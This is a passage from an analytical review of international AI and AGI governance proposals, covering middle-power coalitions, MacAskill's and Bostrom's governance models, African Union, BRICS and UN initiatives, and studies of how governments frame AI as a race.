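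The authors share Aschenbrenner's belief that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate all others, but they reject his conclusion that America must win and argue that no country should be allowed to. They frame the problem as shared, although their remedy involves coercing the two countries most responsible for it.

### Can countries without frontier laboratories bind those that have them?

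Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for being honest about what the task would take, but thinks this honesty makes it impossible to sell to governments. He argues that each member would gain by leaving the coalition and making its own deal with Washington. Governments already short of money and worried about their security would have to put both their finances and their security at risk for a global cause.

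Leicht also argues that the EU can no longer rely on the gentler method of influencing foreign companies by regulating access to its large market. That worked best while technical officials could settle the details quietly, and AI is now too prominent for that. If a European rule seriously hampered an American developer, he expects the company would enlist the White House. He has even less hope for the United Nations, which he says has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. Attempts to restrain American AI from abroad might also backfire by letting opponents portray safety as a foreign idea.

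The best reply is that the middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every country, provided that its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The team is describing the leverage that a coalition including the United States would have over countries outside it, but the middle powers have some of the same leverage. Leicht concedes this, but thinks that using it would be "economically suicidal". He adds that governments might try it anyway if AI damaged them badly enough.

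Even with leverage, the coalition could struggle to hold together while using it, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence and Washington could pressure them one at a time. One of the plan's authors later acknowledged in an online discussion that the first version didn't deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. He also said the plan would need leaders who were convinced superintelligence threatened their countries, because shallower motives would be easy to overcome. The right to self-defence has a similar weakness, since few middle powers could credibly threaten to attack a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

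The plan's success could depend on timing. The authors admit that even complete economic isolation might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach. An embargo on chipmaking equipment would also work slowly, because a country would keep the chips it already has. The plan would therefore be most effective years before superintelligence, when governments have the least reason to accept its costs.

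Leicht would rather have safety experts help middle powers prepare for AI that others build. He wants stronger defences against criminals who use AI, and a plan in case foreign companies take over much of the work that a country's own people now do. The American government could tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a European or Canadian government might have nothing to tax. He allows that countries strengthened this way could influence AI development later.

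A strategy in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, likewise advises against a race to catch up. Middle powers would secure access to American AI and keep some bargaining power by building things that AI needs, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors. Those with nuclear weapons would make sure they could still retaliate after an attack. The middle powers would use this bargaining power to get a guarantee that a future superintelligence would refuse to crush them. However, nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably keep such a promise, or how a foreign government could check that it would.

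### Accepting American leadership

Other Forethought authors would let a superpower lead but try to limit what it can do with the lead. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher, and Rose Hadshar look to Intelsat, which was founded as an international organisation to own and run a global system of communications satellites. They think it is a better guide than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, not for war or pure science.

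MacAskill gives a fuller design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the gains from an international project would come from giving it a monopoly on developing AGI, at least in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, with votes based on how much of it each owned. The United States would hold 52 percent. Members would ban frontier training elsewhere and divide control of the computing power and of the finished models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Sharing the cost gives the United States one reason to join.

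With 52 percent of the votes, the United States would win any decision that needed only a simple majority. The other members would depend on higher thresholds for important decisions and on their share of the computing power, which they could lose if all the data centres were on American soil. MacAskill defends the American majority as more feasible, arguing that the United States can build AGI without partners and would be unlikely to join a project in which others could outvote it. His plan would give the other democracies a minority share of something they would otherwise not control.

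MacAskill's plan is similar enough to Amodei's entente that an American reader might confuse them, but the two guard against different threats. Amodei sees American and democratic leadership as protection from autocracies. MacAskill also wants protection from the country that builds AGI first, in case it stops being a democracy. His plan doesn't make a good outcome depend on beating China, although a coalition of democracies with a monopoly on AGI would look much like Amodei's entente to the Chinese government.

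*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes another way to restrain the leader. An international organisation would control computing resources, and every participating country would also be able to monitor and halt dangerous development itself, without having to win a vote. But any member could then threaten to stop the project in order to get something else.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, the Swedish-born philosopher who coined "decisive strategic advantage", proposes spreading ownership of AGI instead of control. One or more companies would develop AGI within rules set by a government, and people and institutions around the world could buy shares. The companies would have stricter internal governance than usual, and further measures would reduce the risk that a government seized the investors' property. Bostrom acknowledges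 that the model is imperfect but recommends it because it gives outsiders a stake, fits the existing motives of companies and governments, and could start quickly. An international laboratory might take years to set up, which is a serious drawback if AGI is close.

Suppose a Canadian pension fund owned 1 percent of a company that built AGI. Its members might become very rich, but they would have no say over whether the company released a dangerous system. They would also depend on the host government, which could tax the profits heavily or take the company over. People without savings would own nothing unless someone bought shares for them. Bostrom's supporters can answer that the model also allows for public-private partnerships and international agreements, and that it includes government regulation of the company. That answers the charge that the model neglects safety, but the regulator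 would still most likely be the American government.

### Autonomy in practice

The worry about depending on the US government has grown more concrete since June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic took the model offline. A European company that had built a product on the model would have lost access to it without any European official having a say.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, recommends "sovereign AI" strategies for middle powers. It uses the term to mean an ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, which is broader than building everything at home. A commentary in Science|Business, a Brussels-based publication on research policy, takes a harder line, arguing that Europe cannot remain dependent on AI developed elsewhere and calling for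 a pan-European research centre to restore its technological sovereignty.

The commentary accuses the European Commission of playing with words by talking about a CERN for AI without proposing anything on that scale. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly think that the AI Factories, an EU programme that gives start-ups and academic researchers access to computing power, are useful but too small and scattered to produce a frontier model. These critics share the EU's stated goal but doubt that the EU will pay for it.

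In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Siyi Liu of the University of Cambridge calls AI independence unattainable for middle powers and advises small groups of them to combine complementary strengths. Chip supply chains support her assessment. A European laboratory could own its data centres and train its own models, but it would still need chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make, so Washington could restrict the chips instead of the models.

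Supporters of autonomy can reply that partial independence is still valuable. A government that cannot buy new chips can keep using the ones it has for several years, whereas a company can cut off access to its model overnight. An openly published model that runs on local computers gives much of the same protection and costs far less than a new frontier laboratory, although it may not be as good as the best commercial models.

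Concern about autonomy extends beyond the countries at risk. *Middle power AI agency*, from the American think tank Brookings, warns that Europe, Japan and others could fall "irretrievably behind", and recommends that their governments commit to buying from one another's firms. Guaranteed public orders would help those firms raise money and give them operational data to learn from. The scheme could operate within American-led initiatives such as Pax Silica where interests coincide, and separately where countries need their own capacity. Its success would depend on whether, say, a French ministry would buy a Japanese or Canadian system when a better American one was available.

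## Global South proposals: access, capacity and a seat at the table

A promise by European and Japanese ministries to buy each other's AI helps only countries with AI firms. Many governments in Africa, Latin America and Asia face more basic problems. Power cuts are common in most African countries, and few of these governments help write the rules for technology their citizens already use. Their proposals mostly have a development-access framing. They ask for computing power, training and influence, and rarely mention AGI.

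### The argument from unequal access

AI developers need computing power, data and skilled people, and a few countries have most of each. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. According to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), Africa has 15 percent of the world's people but had only 1.8 percent of its large data centres in 2023 (about 97 of 5,364). Africa's data centre supply meets about a tenth of its demand.

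Data and skills are just as unevenly distributed. Only 37 percent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 percent of people worldwide, so African languages and habits appear less often in the data that companies use to train AI. The shortage of skills begins in childhood. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Many who do become AI researchers move abroad for better pay and equipment.

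Countries without these resources have to buy systems designed for other places. A medical model trained on American patient records, for example, might work badly in a rural Kenyan clinic. The payments go to companies that already lead, which use the money to hire more researchers and build more data centres. Okolo and Raji call the result a cycle of dependency.

The countries and companies that lead in AI also write most of the rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), the body found that the seven wealthy countries of the G7 belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was the body's principal researcher.

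That finding depends on which efforts count as prominent. The advisory body can't have included UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, because UNESCO's members adopted it unanimously, so almost every country would have belonged to at least one effort. Countries are also sometimes absent without having been excluded. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. It is open to countries outside Europe, but none of the five had signed by July 2025.

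Still, Okolo and Raji complain that organisers invite poorer countries to the sidelines of meetings, or ask them to sign agreements others have already drafted. If the rules reflect other people's problems, most of the world misses out on both the benefits of AI and the protections against it. Chesterman similarly writes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed uses".

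China complicates this argument. Okolo and Raji describe power over AI as largely Western but call China a notable exception. By their figures, it holds 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, against 14.2 percent for the United States. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, but China clearly plays an active part in AI development. Its rise shows that a developing country can catch up, although few others have its population, industry or public funds.

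Chesterman also suggests that the most important divide may be between governments and companies rather than between rich and poor countries, since companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models counted in 2022. If he is right, a seat at an international meeting may give a country less influence than it appears to, because companies make the decisions that matter.

### Building capacity in Africa

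The African Union's Executive Council adopted its AI strategy in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024, for governments to carry out between 2025 and 2030. The strategy isn't binding, and most of its requests are to Africans. The African Union asks member states to write national AI plans, train specialists and persuade them to stay, and raise money at home. It asks African businesses to invest in AI. Foreign development partners should help with data, computing power and skills, but the African Union wants African money to come first, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". That phrase belongs to an autonomy framing, which the strategy combines with its main framing, access.

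The priorities are agriculture, health, education and adapting to climate change. Examples include tools that identify crop diseases, help doctors read medical images and warn of floods. None of this needs AGI, and some of it already exists on a small scale.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The strategy uses an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.2 to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and calculates that a 5 percent share would bring Africa $110 to $220 billion. But the 5 percent is an assumption, and the African Union says evidence about AI's effects on the continent is lacking.

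The strategy warns of bias, lost jobs, surveillance, disinformation, water and energy use, and damage to African cultures. It also describes how a military AI system could start a spiral by wrongly predicting a conflict, so that one country prepares for it and its rivals respond in kind. The strategy doesn't mention AGI. Its only reference to human extinction or anything close to it is a recommendation that the African Union Commission lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

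The African Union wants an independent regional board to review applications from research groups that plan new, large-scale systems with significant effects on African societies. This proposal could apply to very powerful AI, but the groups most likely to build superintelligence are in the United States and China, and they have no obvious reason to apply.

The strategy gives more practical reasons why Africans are missing from international discussions: most meetings take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, and some debates are too technical for the officials who attend. It proposes training diplomats, agreeing on common positions beforehand and bidding to host events. Rwanda hosted a large AI summit in April 2025, where 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI. The declaration came with a proposal for a $60 billion investment fund.

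Okolo and Raji go further and want poorer countries to redesign the forums, with rotating leadership and working groups that can make decisions. They also propose policy centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, technical standards that work with slow internet connections, and "AI development bonds" to pay for research. The countries that most need the bonds would find them hardest to use, because lenders charge high interest to governments with poor credit.

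Okolo runs an organisation in Washington, and Raji, a Nigerian lawyer, is a doctoral student at the University of Illinois. A classification based on where authors work would therefore count their paper as American, although it is one of the fullest statements of the case for the Global South and neither author frames AI as a race.

### AGI as a problem of concentration

The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, asked for a "prudent approach" to AGI in a statement issued at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. They said that AGI research should be ethical and should help economic growth, especially in developing countries. They warned that AGI could worsen inequality and "create new forms of technological dependence" if a few actors controlled it.

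MIRI's researchers are more worried about AI escaping human control, which the BRICS leaders don't discuss. The leaders ask for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" as a principle, without considering whether developers know how to guarantee it. Wider ownership would remedy the problem the leaders describe, but on MIRI's account it would change only who lost control of AI first.

The rest of the statement is mostly about access and national authority. The leaders want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and each country free to regulate AI at home. They ask development banks to help pay for infrastructure, and standards bodies to avoid rules that keep poorer countries out of the market. They encourage open-source AI and want international cooperation to provide access to AI technology and "critical components". That phrase must include advanced chips, although the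 leaders mention neither chips nor American export controls. The guidelines exclude military uses of AI, which are the uses that most worry Amodei and the Chinese strategists.

It is debatable how far the statement speaks for the Global South. Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China’s initiative* (2025) notes that it resembles Beijing's own proposals. Russia's government also signed it. But Brazil hosted the summit, and its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made the case in his own terms. D’Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, quotes him as saying that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". Governments can agree on a text for different reasons, and a demand for cheaper access to technology would appeal to most developing countries whether or not China made it first.

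The statement also says that countries must avoid "at all costs" fragmented and duplicate efforts to govern AI. A year later, China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia, all BRICS members, founded WAICO. They can argue that an organisation for training and technology supplements the UN's work. Critics could reasonably reply that it is the kind of additional body the leaders warned against.

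### What almost everyone could sign in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Earlier summits in the series were held in Britain, South Korea and France, all rich countries. The New Delhi declaration lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States and China both signed, as did India, Brazil and many African states.

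The participants agree that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". They support affordable connectivity, skills training, energy-efficient AI and wider access to research equipment. Several projects accompany the declaration, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. All are voluntary, and the signatories only "take note" of most of them.

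The declaration doesn't assign tasks to anyone in particular. It doesn't specify how much computing power rich countries should share, or set a date by which poorer ones should have it. On safety, it recognises the importance of secure AI and "industry-led voluntary measures". It doesn't mention AGI or loss of control.

This vagueness helps explain the long list of signatories. The Trump administration could endorse shared benefits without changing its export controls, and China could do so without opening its data centres to inspectors. The declaration is good evidence that almost any government will agree on access in public, but much weaker evidence that any of them will fund it.

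### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The BRICS leaders put more hope in two UN institutions that were still being planned when they met in Rio. They wanted developing countries to have a real role in both. The General Assembly created them the following month.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish an annual summary that informs policy without recommending any. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies, academics and civil society can discuss the panel's findings and compare experiences. The General Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

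The Dialogue addresses the complaint about exclusion more directly than the New Delhi summit does, because every UN member has a right to take part. Malawi, for example, can send a minister without an invitation from the G7. But the General Assembly gave neither institution the authority to make rules, share computing power or inspect laboratories, and it limited both to civilian AI. The right to attend also doesn't include funding for travel to Geneva or for the specialists who prepare a minister's position.

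The panel may matter more to plans for superintelligence. Without it, a government that has no AI safety researchers must rely on American companies, their American critics, or the Chinese government for its view of the danger. An assessment by scientists from many countries could be easier to trust. It might persuade some governments that loss of control is their problem too. But the panel might instead report that experts disagree, which would give cautious governments little to act on.

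### India and Brazil

India and Brazil support wider access to AI, but are also trying to build their own AI industries. Both signed the BRICS statement, which defends every country's right to "foster technological autonomy". Okolo and Raji describe India's growing AI capabilities as a challenge to the established powers. According to Oneindia's *New Delhi Declaration On AI Adopted* (2026), the Indian government secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments at its own summit. Companies may not honour every commitment, but even a fraction of that sum is far more than most developing countries could attract.

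Brazil has a national AI strategy and has been considering a law that would sort AI systems by risk, require assessments before developers release them and penalise violations. This resembles the European approach. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Chile and Mexico have considered similar bills. The Santiago Declaration of 2023, a regional agreement among Latin American governments, stresses human rights and the protection of indigenous knowledge. These priorities may seem remote to an African government whose main concern is getting electricity to a data centre.

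Brazil joined WAICO at its founding, but India did not. India has a long-running border dispute with China and wants to speak for developing countries itself, either of which could explain its absence. Brazil has no comparable conflict with China, and joining gives it another source of technology without obliging it to leave any Western group.

WAICO attracts many members because it puts their concerns first. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) cites an academic comparison of WAICO with fifteen other AI governance bodies, in which none of the eight run by Western or like-minded countries put development at the centre of its work. Xiong (2026), writing sympathetically in the Orinoco Tribune, argues that developing countries first need the means to build, use and govern any AI at all, and have little reason to begin by asking how to govern frontier systems they don't build.

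Xiong draws on Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who wants cooperation to move from giving countries permission to use AI towards building it with them. Shen warns against closed systems that tie a country to a single supplier, and against the waste of rebuilding everything from scratch. His advice is sensible, but it applies to Chinese suppliers as well. A health ministry that can't maintain or replace its system is equally dependent whether the supplier is Chinese or American.

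### Does access distract from catastrophe?

People who fear superintelligence can object that a fair share of AI is worth nothing if AI kills everyone. On this view, the plans for access treat a possible catastrophe as one concern among many, or leave it out. They might even increase the risk, because more chips in more countries would be harder to track, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

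Some of this conflict is avoidable. The African Union wants to use AI in farming and medicine, which doesn't require superintelligence, so a country could accept a ban like MIRI's on more powerful models and still gain most of what it wants. The conflict over chips and openness is harder to avoid. The BRICS leaders want access to critical components and open-source development, whereas Aguirre and MIRI want to monitor advanced chips closely and deny them to countries that stay outside an agreement. A government that already resents American export controls might see little difference between a denial meant to protect America's lead and one meant to protect humanity.

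Supporters of access can therefore reply that a safety plan that ignores their concerns won't win broad consent. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for this. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and progress towards disarmament. Almost every country eventually joined, but India refused, objecting that the treaty favoured the nuclear powers, and later built its own weapons. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China vetoes, so it is open to the same objection.

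The strength of this reply depends on how many countries a safety agreement needs. Today it may need few, because few countries build leading AI or make its chips, so most of Africa could stay out without weakening the agreement much. It would need more if training became cheap enough for many countries to build dangerous AI, as MIRI's researchers expect unless research is limited, or if Chinese companies began selling advanced chips widely. The middle-power plan from Conjecture and ControlAI would need developing countries from the start because of its population threshold.

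The consent argument shows why a safety plan should offer access, but access alone doesn't make a plan safe. A government could receive all the training, data centres and votes it has asked for and still be unable to stop an American or Chinese company from losing control of a superintelligence. It would also need some power over the companies, such as a right to inspect their laboratories or a say in whether they may continue. The African Union, the BRICS leaders and the New Delhi signatories have not asked for any such power.

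## What studies of government texts, votes and opinion show

Finding out how common a framing is among governments requires reading many documents in a consistent way, and a few from the African Union, BRICS and New Delhi are not enough. Several research teams have tried this, and their results seem at first to conflict. One finds the United States and China racing each other, while another groups the United States with Bangladesh and China with Japan.

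### Two racers and a bystander

Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, compared how the United States, China and the European Union write about AI competition. They read 81 official documents from 2016 to mid-2023, including national strategies, white papers and policy reports. They treated each power's documents as a story with a setting (what kind of world the government believes it is in), protagonists (how it describes itself and others) and a plot (where events are heading). This method is well suited to finding race framings, because a description of a race almost always includes a rival and some idea of winning.

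In the American narrative, the United States leads in AI and China threatens that lead. Europe is a like-minded partner, but its regulations make it difficult to work with. The goal is to win the race, or at least not to lose it. This is a race framing in the strict sense, because American officials present leadership in AI as a condition of their country's global status.

Chinese officials also describe a competitive world, in which AI helps "rejuvenate" the nation and China overtakes the United States, becoming an AI superpower by 2030. But Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues find that China's public documents give more weight to economic and social change than to military uses, and that Chinese officials want to avoid international isolation, partly through partnerships with the Global South.

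EU officials see fierce competition too, but they would accept being one leader among several and hope trustworthy AI will become a European trademark. The three researchers conclude that a race between the United States and China is intensifying and that the EU is closer to a bystander.

Their conclusion about China is compatible with the evidence that Beijing had no state project to reach AGI first, since leading in AI can also mean leading in factories and exports. The documents can't show whether a government believes what it says in them. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues suggest that all three powers may partly be seeking status, as governments did with earlier prestigious technologies.

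The sample covers only three powers, so it can't show whether Japanese or Brazilian officials write in the same way. It also ends two years before *America's AI Action Plan* and China's thirteen-point plan, both from July 2025. Davutoğlu compares those two documents and finds very different styles of governance but the same underlying motives of control, legitimacy and influence. This is one person's reading of two texts, and motives are harder to establish than framings.

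Europe plays a more active part when the competition is over who sets the rules. *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence*, a frame analysis in the journal *Global Policy*, describes China, the United States and the EU as all competing for leadership on AI regulation. Each wanted to be seen as leading, and this seemed to take priority over concrete ideas for coordinating regulation.

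National governments within Europe also use competitive language. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 strategies from the European Economic Area, held three interviews and spent six months observing committees that were drafting strategies. They found that the drafters deliberately set fear against hope to create urgency, partly through warnings about falling behind and promises of leadership.

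As with the Chinese military writers, though, a fear of falling behind isn't always a race framing. A Danish minister may simply want Danish companies to be more productive. Bucher and colleagues studied how drafters try to persuade their readers and didn't measure whether they succeeded.

### Why the United States can belong with Bangladesh

In May 2026, Antoine and Chalmers published a broader comparison, *How countries write their AI futures*, on LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog. They took the latest national AI strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database of governance documents that they co-founded. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their scoring doesn't rely on keywords, so two governments can score alike even if they use different vocabulary.

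Software then sorted the countries into four groups with similar scores.

| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, leaning to ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, leaning to the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Argentina |
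| Little emphasis on any theme | Finland, Cyprus, United Arab Emirates, Jamaica, Malawi |

Antoine and Chalmers argue that the usual division into American, European and Chinese models poorly describes what governments write. EU members appear in all four groups, and Japan would not usually be described as following a Chinese model.

This is a good argument against sorting countries into three blocs, but not against a race between the United States and China, because none of the eight themes is rivalry. A strategy with ten pages on data centres and growth would get nearly the same scores whether the government wanted to stay ahead of China or create jobs in Dhaka. The American document in this analysis was the Action Plan, which opens with a race for global dominance. The groups show what governments want from AI and how they would govern it, but they don't test for race framing. Landwehr-Matlé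 and colleagues' findings on rivalry are therefore compatible with Antoine and Chalmers' findings on priorities.

The groups also depend on which document represents a country. Antoine and Chalmers say the legislative recommendations the American government issued in March 2026, eight months after the same administration's Action Plan, would put the United States elsewhere on their map. If one government's position can change that much between documents, a small gap between two countries means little.

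A team led by J.P. Singh at George Mason University in Virginia used a method that can detect rivalry and got a different result. Singh describes the work in El Financiero's *La gobernanza global de la IA en la sombra* (2026). The researchers applied topic modelling to the national AI strategies that more than 70 countries have published since 2016. Topic modelling software looks for words that tend to occur together, so the topics come from the documents rather than from a list drawn up beforehand.

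Singh reports that EU countries clustered around balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries around building on their existing digital infrastructure. China and the United States did not cluster with each other or with any other country. Each had its own strategy, centred on global dominance, research and scientific capacity. He also found links across regions, with Spain belonging to both the EU and Latin American groups.

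EU members group together in Singh's analysis, while Antoine and Chalmers divide them among four groups, although both teams read national strategies. Better software wouldn't necessarily settle which is right. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents research in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge used AI to read 63 UN documents in four ways. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four. Researchers have to choose according to their purpose, and one studying whether texts frame AI as a race needs a method that records mentions of rivals.

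Temirlan Zhumadilov of the University of Melbourne has designed a method that comes closer to this. Zhumadilov explains in *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* that a frame combines a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. This is close to the definition of framing as a main problem and what would solve it. Zhumadilov uses language models to extract frames from the strategies of 86 countries, published between 2017 and 2026 in many languages, and has people check the results. Each strategy then gets scores that show how it divides its emphasis among several frames.

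In the preliminary results, most governments combine several frames, and building capacity is the most common emphasis. Frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology appear mostly among lower-income countries and middle powers. This supports treating development access and autonomy as separate framings that can appear in one text. Zhumadilov plans to relate the scores to each country's income, region, type of government and AI capacity. These influences will be hard to separate for the two leading countries, the United States and China, because each is a single case.

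### What fifteen governance bodies put first

Governments also write jointly, through treaties and international organisations. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen AI bodies and agreements, including WAICO, which China launched to widen access to AI. AI Central's point about development and the Western-led bodies comes from this June 2026 draft.

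The researchers recorded who may join each body and how much formal structure it has. To score each body's priorities, they rated its emphasis on each of several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, added the ratings for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. Scores can range from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the G7's code of conduct −1.5, the UN's scientific panel and dialogue 0, and WAICO +2.

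Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap, because no existing organisation focuses on development and admits every country regardless of its political values. The gap is smaller than they suggest, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all and scored +1, only half a point below the 2023 Chinese initiative that WAICO grew out of.

The formula can also give the same score to texts with broad and narrow concerns. A document that fully stressed all five principles would score +1 (3 minus 2), and so would one that stressed only development. The score is therefore a poor description of texts like Xi's speech in Shanghai, which asked for both human control and help for poorer countries. The formula also leaves out rivalry, so a low score doesn't mean that a body's members are racing.

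The authors acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently and that they haven't yet tested this. They also coded WAICO from a statement of China's intentions, before its founding agreement existed, so its score of 1 out of 5 for formal structure is out of date.

They made their argument testable by predicting, among other things, that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies. The membership so far, mainly Asian, African and Latin American, fits that prediction. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but their paper is hardly promotional, since they wrote that nobody yet knew who would pay for WAICO or who would make its decisions.

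### Race talk in the news

Newspapers might reflect the views of people outside government better than official documents do. In *A 'New Arms Race'?*, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared coverage of AI, China and the United States in the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*. They analysed 3,055 news texts, partly by hand and partly with software that recognises the names of people, places and organisations.

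Both newspapers described AI as versatile and full of potential, but they differed over risk and conflict, and Nguyen and colleagues describe those differences as cultural. The *Washington Post* was more critical of AI, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence.

The difference may be national, but one newspaper per country isn't enough to tell. The *South China Morning Post* is an English-language paper in Hong Kong with many foreign readers, so it doesn't represent the press in Beijing well. A comparison of the *Washington Post* with the *Wall Street Journal* might also find a difference in how critical they are, even though both are American. To call the difference national, a researcher would need to compare several newspapers from each country and show that those from the same country resemble each other.

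Two older studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) record how talk of an AI race spread before most of today's transition plans appeared. For the first, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, and counted those that described AI as a contest in any terms, from "arms race" to "battle for talent". The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015.

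Most of the writers used competition to explain events. Calls to act on it were more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in Reuters. Among Americans, people from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense most often used competition as a reason to act. Outside the United States, this argument came most often from the French and Russian governments, so it was not limited to Washington and Beijing.

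The second study, by CSET, covered more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four popular ways of writing about AI: competition between powers, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. By 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. But more than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four, and many were ordinary financial reporting. A researcher who collects only articles about geopolitics will therefore find a lot of race talk and may overlook how much AI coverage doesn't include it. Both studies end before ChatGPT, so they don't show what the share is today.

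### Who signed in Paris and New Delhi

Officials can easily write about cooperation, so how their governments respond to another country's text is a useful check. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The signatories also warned against "market concentration" and wanted AI to be sustainable. The official text, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, includes a promise to bridge digital divides. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later total of 64, including Australia, Singapore and the African Union Commission.

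The United States and Britain didn't sign the declaration. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason and that a British spokesperson said the country would join only initiatives in its national interest. The British government also complained that the declaration wasn't practical enough and offered little on global governance. Counting both refusals as a rejection of cooperation would probably misread the British one.

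A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Russia, Japan and France, according to ThePrint (2026). The American government still aimed for dominance. It had the same president, and the Action Plan had appeared between the two summits. The New Delhi text may have been easier to sign because it was vague, but the Paris declaration wasn't binding either. Washington may have objected to the Paris passages on sustainability and market concentration, or it may have had diplomatic reasons to please India. The United States signed the second declaration after refusing the first, without changing its policy, so a signature is weak evidence of how a government sees AI.

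### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

In the same month as the New Delhi summit, the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

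The American representative called the panel and the accompanying dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Her reasoning closely matches the Action Plan's. If AI decides the contest between states, a government that expects to win has little reason to let the others supervise it. But the panel cannot regulate anything, so she was objecting to what it might lead to.

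WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere joined Russia and China in voting for the panel, which the United States opposed. The vote set the United States against nearly every other country that voted, rather than dividing democracies from autocracies as Amodei's coalition would require.

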